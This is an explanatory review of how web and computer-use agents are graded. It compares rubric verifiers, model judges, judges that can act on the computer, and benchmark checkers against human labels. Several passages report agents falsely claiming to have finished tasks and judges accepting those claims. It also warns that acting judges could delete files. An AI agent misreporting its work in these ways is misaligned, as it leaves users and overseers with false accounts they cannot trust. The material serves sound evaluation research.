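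A common fault in rubrics is what Rosset and colleagues call a phantom criterion, a requirement that the user never stated. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville on the ticket site Eventbrite, then find songs on Spotify by any of the performers. An old rubric also gave one point each for ticket information, a link to the event and links to Spotify. The agent earned 5 of 9 points (0.56) and failed, because they require a process score of at least 0.8 to pass. The improved rubric dropped those three criteria, and the same run passed with 5 of 6 points (0.83). They now instruct the model to include in the rubric only what the task requires.

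Phantom criteria don't explain every such reversal. In another example, the agent had to find the cheapest well-rated hotel in Jakarta for a three-night stay, and then the nearest coffee shop. Its score rose from 2 of 8 under the old rubric to 9 of 9 under the new one. Two phantom criteria made up 4 of the original 8 points, but without them the score would still have been only 2 of 4. The rest of the change came from the hotel search. The judge gave the agent 0 of 2 points for finding the right hotel under the old rubric and full marks under the new one.

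Cascading errors occur when an agent loses points several times for one mistake. An agent had to list the members of the bands NSYNC and Backstreet Boys, pick the one with the longest last name and find that person's net worth. It chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is one letter longer. Suppose the rubric gives 4 points for the list, 3 for the choice and 3 for the net worth. If the agent also loses the net worth points because of its wrong choice, it gets 4 of 10. Rosset and colleagues instead judge each criterion by whether the agent acted reasonably on the information it had at that point. The agent then gets 7 of 10, because it looked up the net worth of the person it had chosen.

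The higher score makes sense only because the separate outcome verdict still records a failure.

### The process score and criteria that don't apply

The verifier writes the rubric before it has information about what happened, such as whether a flight exists or a product is in stock. It therefore marks some criteria as conditional and decides later whether they apply. It leaves out those that don't apply from both the points earned and the points available.

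In one task, the user wants to know the price of a window seat on direct AirAsia flights from Singapore to Langkawi and back on given dates, or to be told that no such flights are available. The last criterion applies only if direct flights exist, as they did in the run that Rosset and colleagues show. The right-hand column below shows what would have happened if there had been none and the agent had correctly said so.

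| Criterion | Flights exist (actual run) | No flights (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| Search AirAsia for the right flights | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Find out whether direct flights exist both ways | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Report the price of a window seat | 1 of 4 | Does not apply |
| Process score | 10 ÷ 13 = 0.77 | 9 ÷ 9 = 1.00 |

If the last criterion still counted when there were no flights, the agent would score 9 out of 13, or 0.69. It would fall below the 0.8 threshold because it didn't report a nonexistent price.

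### Obstacles and mistakes

Rosset and colleagues distinguish uncontrollable failures, which don't lower the process score, from controllable failures, which do. Uncontrollable failures come from obstacles such as a login page for which the agent has no password, a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep programs out), a sold-out product or a business that has closed. Controllable failures include choosing the wrong product, making things up, ignoring an available filter and giving up after one attempt.

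| Situation | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A CAPTCHA blocks the agent, which reports it clearly and stops | Success | Failure |
| The agent gets around a blocked site and finds the right result elsewhere | Success | Success |
| The agent chooses the wrong product or date | Points deducted | Failure if it affects the goal |
| The agent stops before paying, without permission to pay | Success | Success |
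| The agent stops before paying, despite having permission | Failure | Failure |
| The request lacks a necessary detail and the agent asks for it | Success | Success |

The boundary between controllable and uncontrollable failures is unclear. An agent that meets a CAPTCHA, reports it and stops gets full process credit, but "giving up after a single failed attempt" is listed as a controllable failure. The judge has to decide whether the agent should have tried another website.

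Two of the outcome verdicts also don't quite match the question of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Rosset and colleagues count a run as a success when the agent stops at the payment page or replies with a question, because it has done all it should do without further instructions, even though the user doesn't have the product yet. That is a sensible way to treat a cautious agent, but their outcome verdict therefore sometimes measures correct behaviour instead of a finished task.

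### Matching evidence to criteria

WebJudge gives each screenshot one rating for the task as a whole. The Universal Verifier rates each screenshot against every criterion, which produces a relevance matrix with a row for each screenshot and a column for each criterion. The rows below come from a run in which the agent had to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health magazine and buy it on Amazon.

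| Screenshot | Identify the best face wash | Find it on Amazon | Progress towards buying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 0 | 6 | 10 |

Most agents deal with the parts of a task in order, so high ratings move from left to right as the run progresses. For each criterion, the verifier keeps the k highest-rated screenshots, with k = 5 in the team's cost example. It breaks ties in favor of the later screenshot, which is more likely to show the current state. If a criterion has a screenshot rated above 7, the verifier can ignore earlier ones rated below 5. Selecting screenshots separately for each criterion keeps evidence for an early requirement available even if dozens of unrelated screenshots follow.

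The verifier then scores the rubric again, this time with the screenshots. The first scoring, without them, tests whether the agent's claims follow from what it did. Rosset and colleagues separate the two because a model that sees the screenshots from the start may use them to support a claim that the agent had no basis for making. If the two scorings differ, the claim needs a closer look. Where a claim conflicts with a screenshot, the verifier goes by the screenshot. In the face wash run, the agent lost a point for writing "Caron" when the brand on the page was "Cardon".

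Missing evidence is harder to judge than conflicting evidence. If an agent gives a price that appears in no screenshot, the verifier treats it as invented. If the agent says that a business has no online booking and none of its pages shows any, the verifier accepts this as a fair inference. But if the user asks for the top team in the Western Conference of the NHL, the North American ice hockey league, and the agent checks only the Central Division, the agent fails because the conference also has a Pacific Division. The last two cases differ in whether the missing thing is "commonly known to exist", so the judge has to rely on its own general knowledge, as the human grader did with the UPS services.

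Step 6 handles rubrics that assume something false, such as that a shop still sells a product. The verifier writes a note on how to interpret the criterion given the screenshots.

A rubric can't list everything an agent might do wrong, so the verifier checks for side effects in a separate pass. In one run, the user wanted to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor on Amazon and AutoZone, and the agent also put the sensor in the shopping cart, which no criterion covered. An unrequested change like this usually means the run fails on outcome, and it also loses the agent some process points, depending on how serious it is.

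### Voting and cost

To reduce random variation, the verifier can run steps 7 to 9 several times and take the median process score and the majority outcome verdict. All the runs use the same rubric and the same selection of screenshots, so a phantom criterion or a missed screenshot affects all of them. Rosset and colleagues trace much of the variation between repeated tests of their verifier to how the model writes the rubric, which happens before these runs begin.

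For a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, from which the verifier selected 10 different screenshots, the calls add up as follows:

3 (write, check and first score the rubric) + 47 (rate the screenshots) + 10 (extract evidence) + 5 (remaining steps) = 65

The screenshot calls can run in parallel, and a cheaper model can do the rating. Three votes would add only six calls, for a total of 71, because the expensive part runs once. The count excludes the failure diagnosis in step 10.

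### Judges that act

None of these judges can check what the run didn't record. One agent had to turn on Do Not Disturb mode on a computer running Ubuntu Linux. It opened the notification panel, where the switch was off. When it tried to click the switch, the panel closed, leaving only the desktop visible. The agent reported that it had turned the mode on, but no screenshot showed whether it had.

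Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, use this run to demonstrate VAGEN, a judge that can operate the computer itself. Before it starts, another model summarises each step, keeping what was on the screen and what the agent did but leaving out its plans and intentions. The judge then goes through up to three stages:

1. It reads the task, the summary and the last screenshot, and gives a verdict if these are enough.
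2. If they aren't, it opens earlier screenshots of its choice.
3. If the evidence is still insufficient, it inspects the computer with shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), Python code, or the mouse and keyboard.

The judge answers yes or no and rates its confidence as low, medium or high. In the Do Not Disturb run, it first compared the screenshots from before and after the click, which didn't settle the question. It then checked the live desktop and found a notification about software updates, a sign that Do Not Disturb might still be off. After opening the wrong menu, it found the notification panel and saw that the switch was off. It confirmed this with shell commands and recorded a failure with high confidence.

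Some earlier judges also interacted with the computer, but Cui and colleagues argue that these judges did so even when the recording was enough. In one of them, ProRe, a model plans what to check without direct access to the run or the computer, and another agent carries out the checks. VAGEN works in stages, starting with the evidence that takes the least effort to check. On OSWorld tasks, it looked at an average of about 12 images per run, compared with 24 for ProRe.

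The argument for letting judges act is that checking a task is often easier than doing it. To buy a book, an agent has to search for it, order it and pay, while a judge only needs to open the order page. Cui and colleagues support this with figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed 55.9% of the OSWorld tasks in an average of 28.5 steps. When the same model judged those runs, it agreed with the benchmark's checker 83.1% of the time and needed 17.4 steps. The lower step count is better evidence than the higher percentage, because a judge that accepted every run would already agree 55.9% of the time, whereas an agent that did nothing would complete hardly any tasks. But checking isn't always easier, since a judge may have to repeat most of the search to confirm that an agent found the cheapest certified Porsche 911.

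A judge that acts also needs the computer in the state the agent left it. Saving a copy of that state for every run takes time and storage, and replaying the agent's actions may produce a different state. On a live website, the page may have changed before the judge checks it.

The judge can also destroy evidence or cause other damage. When Cui and colleagues had it judge the same run several times, they limited it to reading so that the computer stayed unchanged between attempts. They enforced this through the judge's instructions and a second model that checked its actions, which is weaker protection than removing its write access. They warn that such judges could delete files, change settings or breach privacy, and recommend running them in isolated environments with limited permissions.

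| Judge | What it sees of the pages | Other evidence | Model calls for 47 screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge | Last k screenshots | Final answer | 1 |
| Pan and colleagues' judge | Last screenshot, or a description of it | Actions | 1 or 2 |
| NNetNav judge | Written summaries of every page change | – | About 47 |
| Single-call judge | Last screenshot or accessibility tree | Actions and reasoning | 1 |
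| WebJudge | Screenshots rated 3 or higher | Actions | 49 |
| Universal Verifier | Best screenshots for each criterion | Actions and final answer | 65 |
| VAGEN | Last screenshot, then others if needed | Summary of actions, and the computer itself | Varies |

### Can an AI agent design the judge?

The Universal Verifier has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts. Rosset, the paper's first author, developed it over three weeks and 32 experiments. The team then tested whether an AI agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, could do the same work. The agent changed the prompts or code, ran the verifier on 140 human-labeled runs and measured its agreement with the labels. It aimed for the highest possible kappa, but the team's rule was to undo any change that made the verifier accept more failed runs.

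In one version of the experiment, the agent started with empty prompts, and a second agent checked that it didn't copy test examples into them. After about a day, the first agent's verifier had levelled off at a kappa of around 0.55, compared with about 0.7 for the human design. Rosset and colleagues describe this as 70% of expert quality in 5% of the time. One day is about 5% of three weeks, but 0.55 is about 79% of 0.7, not 70%.

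Either percentage overstates what the agent worked out alone, because it already had the code that divides the job into steps and a description of the design principles. Its changes were small, such as adjusting a threshold or tightening the wording for one type of failure. The human expert drew broader conclusions from individual errors. When the verifier failed runs over details such as an unproven remark that most Coursera courses are free to audit, the expert added a general rule to separate nitpicks from critical failures. Rules like this produced the largest gains. The experiment tested only one model, and newer ones may need less help.

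In the other version, the agent started from the expert's finished prompts and code, and kept four of the changes it made to them. The most useful change gave the model the rubric score before it decided on the outcome. If that score was 95% or higher, the model had to name a specific critical problem before it could judge the run a failure. Another change made the model list the rules it had applied, because it had been missing some of them in a prompt of about 1,800 lines.

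Rosset and colleagues report that this version surpassed the expert's best result, but chance may explain some or all of the improvement. With identical prompts, kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 across tests. The agent rejected one set of changes because kappa had fallen, then retested the unchanged verifier and found that its earlier high score had been luck. It then tried the same changes again and kept them. The expert and the agent also tuned their designs on the same 140 runs used to test them, so neither kappa measures how well the verifiers would do on new runs.

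## How often do model judges agree with human graders, and why do they err?

Published studies report that model judges give the same outcome verdict as people on anywhere from 48% to 97% of runs. Much of this range comes from how each team tested its judge. *An Illusion of Progress?* reports 85.7% agreement for WebJudge, but Rosset and colleagues found only 64% when they tested the same judge on tasks from the same collection. The errors are more consistent than the agreement rates. Many judges accept an agent's claims about things that never happened, and stricter judges tend to reject more good work.

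### Twelve judges on AgentRewardBench

Lù and colleagues compared the verdicts of 12 judges with labels from human experts. The judges were the NNetNav judge, two versions of the judge by Pan and colleagues, and nine versions of their own single-call judge. They tested the judges on 1,106 of the 1,302 runs and set aside the other 196 for development. No judge reached 70% precision.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
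|---|---|---|
| Single-call judge, GPT-4o, accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Single-call judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Pan and colleagues' judge, description of the screenshot | 67.7% | 71.9% |
| Single-call judge, Qwen2.5-VL, accessibility tree | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav judge | 52.5% | 82.4% |

Of the runs that the best judge accepted as successful, about three in ten had failed. No judge led on every benchmark. The GPT-4o judge had a precision of 94.6% on WorkArena, a set of 18 basic tasks in office software, but only 63.0% on WorkArena++, which combines such tasks into longer ones.

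A judge can have low precision even if it rejects most failures. The published percentages for the three largest benchmarks imply that the experts accepted 250 of 934 runs and that the GPT-4o judge accepted 305, of which 203 had succeeded. The judge therefore accepted 102 of the 684 failures, a false positive rate of 15%. Because failures were much more common than successes, those 102 runs made up a third of the runs it accepted.

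The judges' answers about side effects were much less useful. A judge built on GPT-4o mini flagged 71% of the runs in which experts had seen unnecessary, potentially harmful actions. But only 7% of the runs it flagged contained such actions, so a developer would have to read about 14 flagged runs to find one real case.

### WebJudge and the price of high precision

*An Illusion of Progress?* compared WebJudge with three older judges on runs by six agents. When both used OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs and the WebVoyager judge on 78.7%. With GPT-4o, WebJudge agreed on 83.6% and the WebVoyager judge on 73.9%. The WebVoyager judge couldn't assess SeeAct because it requires a closing message from the agent, but leaving SeeAct out hardly changes WebJudge's average.

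The weakest judge, from the AgentTrek project, agreed with people on 66.9% of the runs by three agents. Those agents succeeded about 30% of the time, so a baseline judge that rejected every run would have agreed with people on about 70%.

The choice of model also changed the kind of error that WebJudge made. With GPT-4o, it overestimated the agents' success rates by 7.8 points on average. With o4-mini, it underestimated all six, by 3.8 points on average. Combining the success rates with the agreement figures gives approximate error rates across all the runs:

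| WebJudge's model | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 11% |
| o4-mini | 9% | 23% |

The same team then tested WebJudge on AgentRewardBench. With o4-mini, its precision was 82.0%, well above the previous best of 69.8%. The team notes that its recall was relatively low but gives no figure. The published success rates and precision make it possible to work one out for the three largest benchmarks, where 250 runs had truly succeeded:

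| Judge | Runs accepted | Of these, truly successful | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-call judge, GPT-4o | 305 | 203 | 67% | 81% | 0.62 |
| WebJudge, GPT-4o | 253 | 182 | 72% | 73% | 0.62 |
| WebJudge-7B | 200 | 146 | 73% | 58% | 0.54 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 150 | 119 | 79% | 48% | 0.49 |

WebJudge with o4-mini missed more than half of the successful runs, and on WorkArena++ it found only 9 of 52. It has the highest precision in the table but the lowest kappa, so how it ranks among these judges depends on its use. A training set of 119 good runs and 31 bad ones may well be better than one with 203 good and 102 bad, but a judge that misses this many successes is a poor choice for measuring an agent's performance.

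WebJudge with GPT-4o accepted 253 runs when 250 had actually succeeded, but 139 of its verdicts were wrong. Its 71 false positives and 68 false negatives nearly cancelled out. A judge can therefore get the overall success rate right while often being wrong about individual runs. A developer who trained on the accepted runs would have 71 failures in the data.

### Three judges on the same runs

CUAVerifierBench allows a more direct comparison, because Rosset and colleagues tested the WebVoyager judge, WebJudge and their own Universal Verifier on the same runs by Fara-7B. In one part of the benchmark, their experts labelled 140 runs on WebTailBench, another collection of web tasks. In the other, the contracted graders labelled the 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web. Rosset and colleagues also tested the two older judges with GPT-5.2, the model the Universal Verifier uses, and left everything else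 unchanged.

The table shows kappa, the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR) for outcome verdicts.

| Judge and model | Kappa, 140 runs | FPR | FNR | Kappa, 106 runs | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
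| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The stronger model mostly made the judge stricter, reducing false positives and increasing false negatives in all four comparisons. On the 140 runs, the WebVoyager judge accepted 10% of the failures instead of 45%, but it rejected 44% of the successes instead of 24%. For WebJudge on the same runs, the extra false negatives outweighed the drop in false positives, and kappa fell from 0.44 to 0.33. Replacing GPT-4o with o4-mini had the same effect on WebJudge in its original study.

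Rosset and colleagues attribute the Universal Verifier's advantage to its design, because it still outperforms the other two judges when all three use GPT-5.2. The size of the gap supports this, but the comparison also favours their judge for reasons other than design. They had tuned its prompts on the 140 runs, while the other two judges kept prompts written for other models and other graders. On the 106 runs, graders gave the reference labels after reading the Universal Verifier's assessment. Measured against the labels they gave before reading it, the verifier's false negative rate was 62%.

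The choice of model matters for the Universal Verifier too. On the 140 runs, it reached a kappa of 0.72 with GPT-5 or o3 and 0.64 with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 had the fewest false positives, so it is still a sensible choice for anyone who mainly wants to avoid passing failed runs.

### Validations inside benchmark papers

Several 2026 papers validate a judge because they use it to choose training data or score their own agents. *CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest agreement. It describes a system that produces tasks and training runs for 16 desktop applications. The judge, GPT-5.4, reads the task, a condensed record of the run and up to 15 screenshots. It gives each run a score from 0 to 1, and the team accepts runs that score at least 0.75. For each application, three graders who didn't know the scores labelled 30 accepted and 30 rejected runs.

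| | Full success | Partial success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 475 | 5 | 0 |
| Judge rejected | 25 | 406 | 49 |

Shi and colleagues count partial success as failure. After weighting the results by how often the judge accepts runs in each application, they report 97.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.94. If partial success counted as success, the judge would be wrong about 431 of the 480 rejected runs, and agreement in the sample would fall to 55%. Their definition suits a filter that should exclude half-finished work. Still, agreement is this high partly because the judge and the graders drew the line between full and partial success in the same place.

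*ANCHOR* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also generates training runs for desktop agents. People agreed with its verifier on 87 of 100 runs (95% confidence interval: 79.0% to 92.2%). The team drew the sample after the verifier had filtered the runs, apparently only from those it had accepted. If so, the 87% measures precision, and the study doesn't show how many good runs the verifier discarded.

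In *StructAgent*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used WebJudge's method with the open model Qwen3.5-27B to score their agent on live websites. The judge matched human labels on 129 of 150 runs, with 7 false positives and 14 false negatives. They report these errors as 4.7% and 9.3%, which are shares of all 150 runs. If half of the runs had succeeded, which is close to their agents' success rates on these websites, the false positives would be 9% of the failed runs and the false negatives 19% of the successful ones. Those rates would be similar to WebJudge's with o4-mini in its original study.

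| Judge's model and study | Runs | How the team chose them | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, WebJudge (*An Illusion of Progress?*) | About 1,800 | All runs by six agents | 85.7% |
| o4-mini, WebJudge (Rosset and colleagues) | 106 | Runs by one small agent | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 (Shi and colleagues) | 960 | Half accepted and half rejected, then reweighted | 97.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (Wei and colleagues) | 100 | Apparently accepted runs only | 87% |
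| Qwen3.5-27B, WebJudge's method (Wu and colleagues) | 150 | A separate validation set | 86.0% |

### Why the figures are not comparable

The last column is not a sound basis for ranking the judges, because its two WebJudge figures differ by more than 20 points even though both come from the same method and model on tasks from the same benchmark. WebJudge was strict compared with the graders in *An Illusion of Progress?*, with a false positive rate of 9% and a false negative rate of 23%, but lenient compared with Rosset and colleagues' graders, with a false positive rate of 40% and a false negative rate of 12%.

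Part of the explanation is probably what the graders could see. Neither WebJudge nor the graders in the original study saw the agent's closing message. Rosset and colleagues' graders took it into account, and they had also become stricter after reading the Universal Verifier's assessment. The studies also used different agents, so the runs may have been harder to judge.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and software tools, removed one of these differences by giving graders the same information as the judge. This tests the judge's reasoning more cleanly, because a disagreement can't come from unequal evidence. But if the record leaves out something important, the graders and the judge will both miss it, and their agreement will make the judge look more reliable than it is.

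A judge's precision also depends on the share of runs that succeeded. The figures in Rosset and colleagues' study imply that about 58% of their set of 140 runs succeeded, compared with 16% of the set of 106. The WebVoyager judge, using GPT-4o, had a precision of about 70% on the first set and 22% on the second. The Universal Verifier's precision fell from about 99% to 62%, although its false positive rate on the second set was only 8%.

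Agreement also depends on who defines the task. In Wei and colleagues' system, a model writes the final task description after the run, based on what the agent did. If the agent chooses font size 19 instead of the requested 20, for instance, a model can revise the task during the run. Verifying such a run is easier than checking one against a customer's original request. Similarly, a team that writes both the judge's instructions and the graders' guidelines can settle unclear cases, such as whether an agent must use a website's sort function, the same way in both.

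This may be why judges often do worse in other researchers' studies. The WebVoyager judge originally agreed with people 85.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70. Agreement was 73.9% to 78.7% in *An Illusion of Progress?*, and 67% and 48% on the two parts of CUAVerifierBench. The tasks, agents and underlying models also changed between studies, so the decline has several possible causes. Still, anyone using a judge on a new agent should have people label a sample of that agent's runs, including ones the judge rejected.

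### What judges get wrong

Lù and colleagues reviewed their GPT-4o judge's mistakes and found several recurring types. One type involved agents that misread the page. For example, an agent had to open the product in the second row and second column, but opened the second product in the first row. The agent wrote in its reasoning that this product was in the right position, and the judge, which had no screenshot, accepted this.

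In another run, the agent had to filter a list by a unique ID. After several failed attempts, it wrote that it had succeeded, although it had never applied the filter. The judge repeated the claim in its explanation. The record already showed the failed attempts, which gave the judge reason to question the claim, so more evidence might not have helped.

The judge also missed details in instructions. In the cereal run, the judge, not the agent, made the false claim of a purchase.

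Sometimes the judge misread an action. One agent had to find the shortest driving time from an animal shelter in Pittsburgh to Schenley Park. It brought up the route and travel time on the screen, but then used the command for reporting an impossible task instead of the one for giving an answer. A version of the judge that received the screenshot accepted the run because the travel time was visible, even though the user had received no answer.

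Lù and colleagues connect these cases to language models' known tendency to agree with what they read, even when it is wrong. This makes an agent's own claim of success a serious problem for a judge. In an example from *StructAgent*, an agent had to fill 21 spreadsheet cells with the host cities of three AI conferences from 2013 to 2019. It declared the task done after filling eight, and a separate check of the cells rejected the claim.

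The AgentRewardBench runs allow a rough estimate of how often agents stop without having succeeded. About 595 of the 1,302 runs ended within the step limit. If 27% of all the runs succeeded, as on the three largest benchmarks, about half of those 595 failed. Some of the agents that failed will have stopped to say that the task was impossible, so the share that wrongly announced success must be lower. A judge that treats stopping as a sign of success would still often be wrong. Training agents on the verdicts of a judge that trusts their claims could also teach them to make more convincing false claims.

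Judges also reject good work because the evidence for it isn't on the screen. Wu and colleagues compared a verifier that relied on screenshots with one that could also inspect files, command output and the state of applications. On 354 desktop runs, with OSWorld's checkers as the reference, the extra evidence raised recall from 0.67 to 0.81, while precision stayed at a little over 0.7. That precision is only slightly better than a verifier would probably have reached by accepting every run (about 0.6), since the agent completed about 62% of the benchmark's tasks.

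The team also reviewed 100 cases in which the two verifiers disagreed about an intermediate step. The verifier with access to files and applications was right in 63, the screenshot-only verifier was right in 31, and 6 remained unclear. In some of the 31, the direct check failed, for instance because it read an outdated state or tested something only loosely connected to the goal. Evidence from files and applications is most useful when the task leaves a clear trace, such as a saved file. It is less useful for judging a document's layout, which depends on how the page looks.

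### Do judges use the screenshots?

If judges readily trust the agent's account, removing the screenshots may change few verdicts. Dong and colleagues tested this with the two models that had labelled their 150 recorded failures. Without screenshots, one model changed 12 verdicts (about 8%) and the other changed 13 (about 9%).

Lù and colleagues found something similar with GPT-4o mini as the judge. When it was given a screenshot of the last page, it had a precision of 64.5% and a recall of 78.3%. When it was given no screenshot or accessibility tree, just the instruction, the web addresses, and the agent's actions and reasoning, precision fell only to 60.7% and recall to 73.9%. Most of its ability to tell success from failure must therefore have come from this text.

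The text is enough to judge many runs, such as those where an agent repeats the same failed click until it runs out of steps. Dong and colleagues' sample contained only recorded failures, most of them genuine, and such runs contain little that would change a model's verdict. Screenshots matter most when the agent's account is plausible but false. A judge can do well on average without screenshots and still fail on those runs, so a test of whether judges use visual evidence should include many such runs.

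### Do judges favour their own models?

A model may also judge agents more generously if they are built on the same model or on another from the same company. *An Illusion of Progress?* acknowledges this bias but argues that it is less of a problem for WebJudge, because WebJudge mainly looks at screenshots of websites rather than model-written text. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it, and WebJudge also reads notes that its own model wrote about the screenshots.

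The success rates published by Lù and colleagues allow a rough test. Their GPT-4o judge and their experts both assessed agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL. On the three largest benchmarks, each agent had 257 runs:

| Agent's model | Successes according to experts | Successes according to the GPT-4o judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 93 | +11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85 | 100 | +15 |
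| Qwen2.5-VL | 58 | 86 | +28 |

The judge was too generous to all three agents, but least generous to the one that shared its model, GPT-4o. Self-preference would predict the opposite. However, the agents made different kinds of mistakes, and Qwen2.5-VL's may have been harder to spot, which could hide a small preference for GPT-4o.

The results from Online-Mind2Web suggest the opposite. People gave OpenAI's Operator a success rate 5 points higher than that of Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7. The gap was about 12 points when WebJudge used GPT-4o and 11 when it used o4-mini, both OpenAI models. With 300 tasks per agent, a shift of 6 or 7 points is close to the limit of what chance could produce. Operator also explores websites at greater length, which may have affected the judge.

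Later studies add only indirect evidence about self-preference. Shi and colleagues' GPT-5.4 judge gave the highest score on their benchmark to GPT-5.5, an agent model from the same company. But GPT-5.5 also came first on OSWorld, where programs grade the results, and the two proprietary models below it finished in the same order on both benchmarks. The ranking can therefore be explained without self-preference, although self-preference could still have increased GPT-5.5's lead.

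A direct test of self-preference would need judges from several companies to assess the same runs by agents from those companies. Lù and colleagues built judges on all four models that powered their agents, so their data would allow this test. If each judge marked more of its own model's failed runs as successful than the other judges did, that would be good evidence of self-preference.

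## How do automatic checkers compare with human graders?

Most published scores for web and computer-use agents come from automatic checkers. People who have reviewed these checkers' verdicts found that the checkers reject many successful runs and accept far fewer failed ones. Error rates vary by benchmark because the checkers test very different things.

### What the programs test

*Beyond Browsing* (2024) describes three kinds of test that WebArena's checkers run. If the task is a question, the checker compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. If the task changes a website, for instance by adding items to a shopping cart, the checker looks for the expected change. If the task is to find a page, the checker tests whether the agent finished at the right web address.

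An exact match requires the answer to be identical to the reference text, while a "must include" match requires only that the answer contain it. In a fuzzy match, a model judges whether the answer and the reference text mean the same thing. According to *Surfer 2* (2025), a report on a computer-use agent, 176 WebArena tasks use "must include" and 45 use an exact match. To test a change to a website, a checker can query the site's database, call its API or read a particular page element, as *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) describes.

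OSWorld's checkers look at the virtual machine after the agent has finished. One function fetches part of the final state, such as a file or a browser setting, and another compares it with what the task's author expected.

WorkArena's tasks take place in ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for IT support and other office work. The checkers for these tasks read the records in the platform's database. If an agent had to file a support ticket, for example, the checker could look up the ticket and compare its fields with the request.

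AssistantBench tests agents on the open web. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) reports that it has 214 tasks, which require more than 525 pages from 258 websites. Evaluators can't inspect these websites' databases, so the checker only compares the agent's final answer with a reference answer. This comparison doesn't show whether the agent found the answer or guessed it.

### A right answer in the wrong form

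In one WebArena task, an agent had to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. It replied, "The closest national park to Portland [...] is Acadia National Park". The checker required an exact match with "Acadia National Park", so it recorded a failure.

A "must include" match would have accepted this sentence, but also a list of every park in New England or a statement that Acadia National Park is *not* the closest. A text comparison loose enough to allow for normal phrasing will accept some wrong answers.

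Lù and colleagues, who report the Acadia case, compared the checkers' verdicts with their experts' labels on the same 1,106 runs they used to test model judges. The checkers had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. The published percentages make it possible to reconstruct the number of runs behind them, and to do the same for the best model judge in that study:

| | Checkers | GPT-4o judge |
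|---|---|---|
| Runs accepted | 197 | 351 |
| Of these, truly successful | 165 | 245 |
| Failures accepted | 32 | 106 |
| Successes rejected | 130 | 50 |
| Precision | 83.8% | 69.8% |
| Recall | 55.9% | 83.1% |
| Wrong verdicts | 162 | 156 |

The checkers and the model made almost the same number of mistakes, but the checkers mostly rejected successful runs, while the model mostly accepted failed ones. A developer collecting successful runs for training would prefer the checkers, because 16% of the runs they accepted had failed, compared with 30% for the model.

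A strict model judge can perform much like a checker. On the three largest benchmarks, the checkers had a precision of 82% and a recall of 52%, while the model judge WebJudge, using o4-mini, had 79% and 48%. WebJudge doesn't need a new program for each task.

The checkers' results vary by benchmark:

| Benchmark | Runs accepted by the checkers | Of these, truly successful | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
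| WorkArena | 34 | 34 | 100% | – |
| VisualWebArena | 54 | 46 | 85.2% | 58% |
| WorkArena++ | 24 | 20 | 83.3% | 38% |
| WebArena | 81 | 64 | 79.0% | 54% |
| AssistantBench | 4 | 1 | 25.0% | – |

The 25% for AssistantBench comes from only four accepted runs, too few for a reliable estimate. The 38% for WorkArena++ is more surprising, since its tasks also take place in ServiceNow. One possible reason is that each task combines several smaller ones, so a run is more likely to miss a detail that the checker requires but an expert would excuse.

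These recall figures assume that the experts were right. The outside expert who worked with Rosset and colleagues rejected 8 of 30 runs that Lù and colleagues' graders had accepted, so some of the 130 rejected successes may really have been failures. If the same share of all 295 expert-approved runs had failed, the checkers' recall would be at most about 76%, and only if they had rejected every one of those failed runs.

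### An audit of 150 recorded failures

Dong and colleagues published an audit of 150 recorded failures in July 2026, with 93 runs from AgentRewardBench and 57 from OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of OSWorld. They picked runs at random but rotated through agents or applications so that no single one would dominate the sample.

The final labels came mainly from people. When the two human groups agreed on a run, Dong and colleagues used their answer. When the groups disagreed, the researchers used the majority answer among the two groups and the two AI models. For the 46 runs that no person reviewed, they used the answer both models gave.

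By these labels, 23 of the 150 failure verdicts were wrong, or 15.3% (95% confidence interval: 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 cases (10.7%), the checker had rejected a successful run. In the other 7 (4.7%), the task was broken, so the failure gave no information about the agent. Another 5 runs (3.3%) remained unclear.

| Benchmark | Runs | Genuine failures | Successes rejected | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
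|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

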